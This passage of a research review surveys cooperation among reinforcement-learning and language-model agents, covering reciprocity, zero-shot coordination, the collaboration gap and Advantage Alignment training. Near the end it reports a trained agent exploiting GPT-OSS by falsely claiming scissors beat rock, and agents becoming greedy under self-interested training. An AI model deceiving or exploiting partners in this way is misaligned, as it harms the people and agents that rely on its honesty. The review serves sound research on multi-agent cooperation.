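| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the Traveller's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10 and can gain by naming one slightly lower than their partner's. Results in this game varied considerably between runs, but in the other two games the reciprocating agent achieved almost complete cooperation.

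PPO gave no weight to its partner's reward in either experiment. It took nearly everything from the unconditional cooperator, and it cooperated with the reciprocating agent because defecting no longer earned it a higher reward. An observer who had seen it only with the reciprocating agent could easily have concluded that it was generally cooperative. The partners also played together throughout learning, so the results do not show how well the method works at a first meeting.

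Punishment helped less in a small version of Clean Up. The combined reward was 14 for two PPO agents, 16 with the reciprocating agent and 18 with the unconditional cooperator, but the margins of error overlap. In this game, both players already gain from a clean river, and the main difficulty is dividing the work. The reciprocating agent fired at its partner far more often than unconditional cooperators did when they played with each other.

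Reciprocity also requires knowing what the partner did. Morri and colleagues' agent sees the whole game and every move. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that agents that can't observe each other's helpful acts have trouble judging whether cooperation will continue.

### Cooperation from varied partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues obtained cooperation without a separate punishment policy or a model of how the partner learns. Their agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma and could base each move on the whole history of the game. Half of the games were with another learning agent, and half were with simple programs. Each program was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of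 the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

With this mixture, agents trained with either of two learning algorithms learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple programs, the learning agents ended up defecting. They also ended up defecting when the researchers kept the programs but told each agent at the start who its partner was.

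Further experiments suggest how the mixture leads to cooperation:

1. Practice with many different programs teaches an agent to work out how its partner plays and adapt within a single game.
2. This makes the agent vulnerable to extortion. A new agent that trained with a frozen copy of it learned to steer it towards cooperating while taking the larger share of the reward.
3. When two such extortionists trained with each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

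This explains why labels were so damaging. An agent that knows who its partner is from the start does not need to infer this from the partner's moves, so the partner has less opportunity to influence it. In the ten-round example, by contrast, the in-group keeps cooperating because of a recognisable signal. A label can therefore support or prevent cooperation, depending on how the agents learned to cooperate.

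The experiment also gives the underdetermination argument some support. Changing either the agents' partners or what the agents knew about them changed whether they cooperated, even though the game and the reward stayed the same. Their cooperation was still conditional. Weis and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own points, and some of the random programs cooperate most of the time whatever their partner does. The best response to such a program is to defect, so the training that taught the agents to cooperate with each other also rewarded them for exploiting partners that don't retaliate.

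## Language-model agents with unfamiliar partners

Language models start with a great deal of knowledge about the world and other players, unlike most of the agents described so far, which began training with none. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of human text, and its developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Two models from different companies may never have practised together, but both can use English and have learned from text about traffic rules, card games and good manners. They can also talk to each other, so a pair without a shared convention can agree on one before starting work.

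Shared conventions from human text and the ability to talk could let language models coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues withheld from their agents the kind of clue that would help Schelling's two friends find each other in New York, but language models have plenty of such clues. An agent that can ask whether its partner means rows or columns doesn't have to guess. However, human text often contains several conventions for the same thing. The date 03/04 means 4 March to an American and 3 April to a British reader. Two models that know both formats still have to pick the same one or realise that they need to ask. Talking also can't remove a conflict of interest. An agent that benefits from breaking an agreement may do so even if both sides understood it. Researchers therefore need separate tests for whether agents can coordinate and whether they are willing to cooperate.

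### Choosing a convention without talking

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written description of the pet game from off-belief learning and told them to aim for a high score with a separately developed partner. Alice can remove the barrier for a guaranteed 5 points or signal to Bob with the light. If there is a probability p that Bob reads the signal as she intends, and he otherwise reads it the opposite way, the light earns 20p − 10 points on average, which is more than 5 only if p is above 75%.

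Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, human habits could justify either code. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither code was inherently better but settled on "light on" for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on" for a dog the natural convention.

Most models did no better when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time without this instruction, but only about 5% of the time with it. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. The models assumed a common code that did not exist. They were not acting selfishly, since the reward was shared.

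More capable models did not reliably do better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always chose the safe solution, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the barrier more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

In other games, strangers coordinated successfully by using the wording as a convention. Hayler and colleagues asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, to write programs for both players in a signalling game with the letters A and C and the numbers 1 and 2. Nearly all the programs paired A with 1 and C with 2, so they worked together almost perfectly. Other-play can't use such labels and would have taken a lower, safe reward. But when a different pairing earned a higher reward, some programs chose that pairing and others kept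 to alphabetical order. The same conflict arose in a lever game where one lever had a slightly higher reward than the rest and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher reward.

Human conventions can also cause trouble if only one partner applies them. In a small version of Hanabi, many failures occurred because the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card would eventually be playable, but the player giving it did not follow that rule. Hayler and colleagues also cite a benchmark of the full game in which the strongest language-model agents averaged about 15 points. The benchmark gave the agents software to help with deductions and let them keep their points after losing their third life. When different models played together, stronger models scored higher, so general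 ability may help more in a long game than in a single ambiguous choice.

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose that all developers add the same short text to their agents' instructions. Agents are instructed to avoid any signal that they could swap for an equivalent one and any division of roles that they could reverse, which is roughly other-play in words. With this text, the models consistently removed the barrier in the pet game. Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of nine games, and GPT-5.2 in five. But the text also led agents to play safe in games where they had time to establish a convention, and it did little for models that wrote programs instead of choosing moves directly. Developers would have to agree on the text beforehand, although a general principle is easier to agree on than a code for every game.

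### Agreeing on a protocol in words

Most practical tasks allow some discussion. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested whether language models can use it to work out a shared way of describing a problem. Two agents have to find a route through a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each has a map, drawn in text symbols, with about half of the squares hidden, and together the two maps show everything. The agents can write whatever they like for up to 50 turns, but both must agree to each move. Another model, GPT-4.1, then extracts the route from the conversation. The score is

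(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance left from the last valid position. If the shortest route has eight steps and the agents stop two steps short of the goal, they score 0.75.

The researchers tested 32 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. With the complete map and no partner, about half of the models solved nearly every maze. About a third of the models scored significantly lower when they worked alone with both half-maps. When two copies of a model each received one half-map, almost every model did significantly worse than it had alone.

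Davidson and colleagues call this drop the collaboration gap. Unlike the gap between self-play and cross-play, it compares two copies of the same model working together with that model working alone. Some of the drop probably comes from having to agree on every move. If each of eight moves had a 5% chance of an uncorrected misunderstanding, about a third of the teams would fail (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%). The gap was especially large for many distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. GPT-5-nano, for example, fell far behind GPT-5.

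Even copies of one model could adopt conflicting conventions. In one conversation between two Grok-3 agents, one gave coordinates as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents had no early sign of the mistake. OpenAI's o3 avoided such problems by opening with a complete coordinate system, its starting position and a request for the missing squares. GPT-4.1-mini explained the map symbols but proposed no system for naming positions. Davidson and colleagues found that, across many conversations, pairs that established common ground scored higher, even after controlling for model family and route length.

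When two different models were paired, their score depended on which spoke first. The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. If the weaker model spoke first, o3 partly copied its style and no longer tried to establish the whole map. A mixed pair usually did no better than its stronger model did with a copy of itself, and it could do worse than either model did with its own copy, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini did together. Grok-3-mini was a particularly good partner because it challenged mistaken moves instead of giving in.

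Davidson and colleagues had o3 start the conversation and then replaced it with a weaker model. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the result, even though o3 had seen only half of the map and so couldn't have given the solution away. Bringing o3 in after two weak models had started talking helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer they had talked. This suggests that many weak models can follow a clear protocol but often fail to propose one.

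All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier. Hayler and colleagues tested newer models, but their agents could not talk, so the results don't show whether the gap has closed.

### Learning what a partner can do

An agent in a larger group also has to find out which partners are reliable. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose between two helpers to answer arithmetic questions over 50 rounds. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model saw each helper's record before every choice. They ran the test 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

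All three models tended to settle on one helper within a few rounds and keep it until the end, and in many runs it was the worse one. A wrong choice is easy to make, because even after ten questions each, the worse helper has the better record about a quarter of the time. The more serious mistake was to stop testing the other helper. A standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated success rate of less-tested helpers usually ended up favouring the better one. The mistake lost the models only about five correct answers over 50 rounds, but the loss would grow in longer tasks or with a larger difference between helpers.

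Choi and colleagues' method, MACE, uses an algorithm to choose an agent's partners. It scores each partner on past success and on how much its answer differs from the agent's own, with a bonus for uncertainty. MACE improved performance in tests with several model families, including on new sets of problems. Simply telling the models to balance exploration with using what they knew often worked worse than choosing partners at random. After an exchange, MACE needs feedback on how good each answer was, which may be impossible to get when nobody can check the work.

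### Reasoning about a partner's reasoning

Predicting a partner's actions helps only if the prediction accounts for how the partner reasons. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built language-model agents that each reason at one of three fixed depths. A depth-0 agent does not predict its partner's actions, and each deeper agent assumes its partner reasons one level below it, much as in k-level reasoning. In one test, two agents repeatedly chose A or B and earned 5 points whenever their choices differed. In other tests, they had to pass each other on a grid or cook in the game Overcooked.

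| Depths of the two agents | Points in the choice game (maximum 75) | Steps on the first grid (limit 30) | Steps on the second grid (limit 30) | Steps in Overcooked (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

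Agents coordinated well only when their reasoning depths differed by one. Two depth-1 agents each predict the other's move and adjust to it, so both change in the same way and still make the same choice. More reasoning by both agents doesn't help if they keep making the same choice. Tossing coins would have earned them 37.5 points on average.

Mu and colleagues also built an adaptive agent that runs all three models of its partner and relies more on those that have predicted best, much as an ad hoc teammate works out a partner's type. This made it a reliable partner for agents that reason to different depths. Adapting may not help if both agents do it. If both always use the model with the fewest errors and begin with the same choice, they could keep switching at the same time. Mu and colleagues' other version can prevent this by picking a model at random, weighted by accuracy. Because the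 experiment used imposed reasoning depths, it doesn't show how deeply language models reason about partners on their own.

Asking agents to predict their partner's next action can even do harm. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had a simulated person and a robot, both controlled by language models, do household tasks together, such as moving plates to the kitchen. The two could not send each other messages. The researchers varied whether the agents could see what their partner was doing, whether they automatically exchanged information about objects when they were in the same room, and whether they had to predict their partner's next action. Across 1,000 tasks, they compared DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

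Seeing the partner's activity reduced wasted effort with every model. Exchanging object information shortened the work by up to 25% but hardly changed how often the agents succeeded. Requiring agents to predict their partner's actions lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information, although the agents mentioned their partner much more often. The two Llama models got even the general type of action wrong more than half the time. The longer instructions, which also listed the partner's possible actions, may have caused some of the harm. In Mu and colleagues' choice game, the outcome depended on one move by the partner, whereas a household task offers many useful things to do, and an agent can often do well by noticing what its partner is already working on.

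### When interests conflict

All these failures occurred even though the agents shared a goal. In games where cooperating can leave an agent worse off, the agent must also be willing to cooperate. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies. The models did as well as the best strategies and sometimes better. They tended not to defect first, retaliated against defection and showed some forgiveness. When an opponent changed strategy, the models adjusted within a few rounds.

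This is encouraging evidence about unfamiliar opponents, but the Prisoner's Dilemma is among the most widely discussed games in the text from which models learn, so a model could do well by repeating well-known advice. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about contributing to a common fund in situations with explicit moral considerations. Language models often failed to act on those considerations, especially when doing so lowered their payoff. Tournaments usually reward reciprocity, so we can't infer from a good tournament record how a model will act when reciprocity isn't rewarded.

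*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports on a 2024 contest that covered a wider range of situations. The contest was held in Concordia, a program in which agents act by describing their actions in words. The organisers tested each entry with unfamiliar players, using the same resident and visitor modes as Melting Pot. The five kinds of scenario were haggling over prices, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to join a strike, forming an alliance between villages and playing social dilemmas on a reality show. In most of them, an agent scored well only if it found an outcome that also benefited others.

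Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all using Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. Each team wrote the code that managed its agent's memory and instructions. The average score in the 14 unseen scenarios was 0.426 out of a possible 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple agent that the organisers provided for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

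A low score can reflect either inability or unwillingness to cooperate. A worker who doesn't join a strike may have lost track of the plan, or may prefer to collect the day's wages while others take the risk. The organisers found both problems. Some agents drifted away from the task, and others made selfish decisions. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios. Because every team used the same small model, the contest is a fair comparison of agent designs but gives no evidence about larger or newer models.

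### Training language models to cooperate

Further training can remove a language model's initial tendency to cooperate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play, rewarding each agent only for its own points. They used a disguised Prisoner's Dilemma and two negotiation games. In every game, all the models ended up playing greedily.

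One of the games, Trust-and-Split, clearly separates ability from willingness. In each round, two players receive hidden rock-paper-scissors hands. Each of ten coins is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests.

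If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so over many rounds each averages 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets 100 points, and both average 50. A player who always asks for everything, paired with a cooperative partner, averages (100 + 5) / 2 = 52.5, while the partner averages (0 + 50) / 2 = 25. Whatever the partner does, always asking for everything raises a player's own average by 2.5 points per round and lowers the partner's by 25. After ordinary training, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. They had the information they needed to cooperate, but their training favoured taking the extra 2.5 points.

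Piche and colleagues' alternative, Advantage Alignment, encourages reciprocity. Ordinary training strengthens a move according to its advantage, meaning how much better than expected the game turned out for the agent after it. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

where A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage from its move at time t, A₂(t) is its partner's, and β sets how much the extra term counts. The sum in brackets is positive if the game has recently gone well for the agent and negative if it has gone badly. Suppose a move costs the agent 1 and gives its partner 3, and take βγ as 1. If the sum is 2, the total is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and training strengthens the generous move. If the sum is −2, the total is −7, and training weakens it.

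The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way eight times for each game, with the current and earlier versions of the same agent as partners. They then tested it with partners not used in training. In Trust-and-Split, these were agents trained on their own points (greedy) and agents trained on the sum of both players' points (cooperative). The table shows the average points per round.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
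|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Reciprocity carried over to both greedy and cooperative new partners. Agents trained on summed rewards did best among cooperators but were open to exploitation. The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners, although they took some advantage of cooperative ones. They took more advantage in the other negotiation game, where they earned 134 points to an unconditional cooperator's 102.7. Their training had rewarded reciprocity, which does not require generosity towards a partner who never retaliates.

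Telling an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the negotiation games, where it is harder to tell what counts as defection. When Piche and colleagues kept the earlier versions as partners but removed the extra term, the agents became greedy in every run, so varied partners alone were not enough in this case. Weis and colleagues got cooperation with varied partners and no such term, but their partners were simple programs with random habits instead of past copies of the same learner.

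The researchers also trained new agents to exploit fixed partners. One agent's partner was GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly. The agent learned to exploit it, partly by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS was willing to cooperate, but it accepted such claims and asked for fewer coins. A new agent facing a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead, because acting greedily no longer benefited it.

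The method produced greedy agents in two of the eight runs, so the averages combine successful and failed training. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the agent began to produce malformed text. In the tests between trained agents, every agent came from the same Qwen model, and the researchers did not pair Advantage Alignment agents from different runs. The results therefore show that reciprocity can extend to partners with other aims, but not that separately trained reciprocal agents will cooperate with each other.

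Other researchers reward or demonstrate moral choices directly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o, one self-interested and one that also gives weight to moral concerns. The researchers calculated the best choices for each type in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then trained the model to imitate those choices. The calculations used one fixed set of beliefs about the other player, and training included no live partner whose behaviour could change. Such training can teach an agent a preference without teaching it to recognise an unusual partner.

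In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained models with reinforcement learning. According to *MoralReason* (2025), the rewards were based on utilitarian and duty-based ethics as well as the game's payoffs, and the trained behaviour carried over to similar games. *MoralReason* objects that the training and test games were too alike to establish broader generalisation. A model could learn which option in a small payoff table is cooperative and apply that rule to another table. In a negotiation like Trust-and-Split, it would also have to work out what its partner values and whether the partner is telling the truth.
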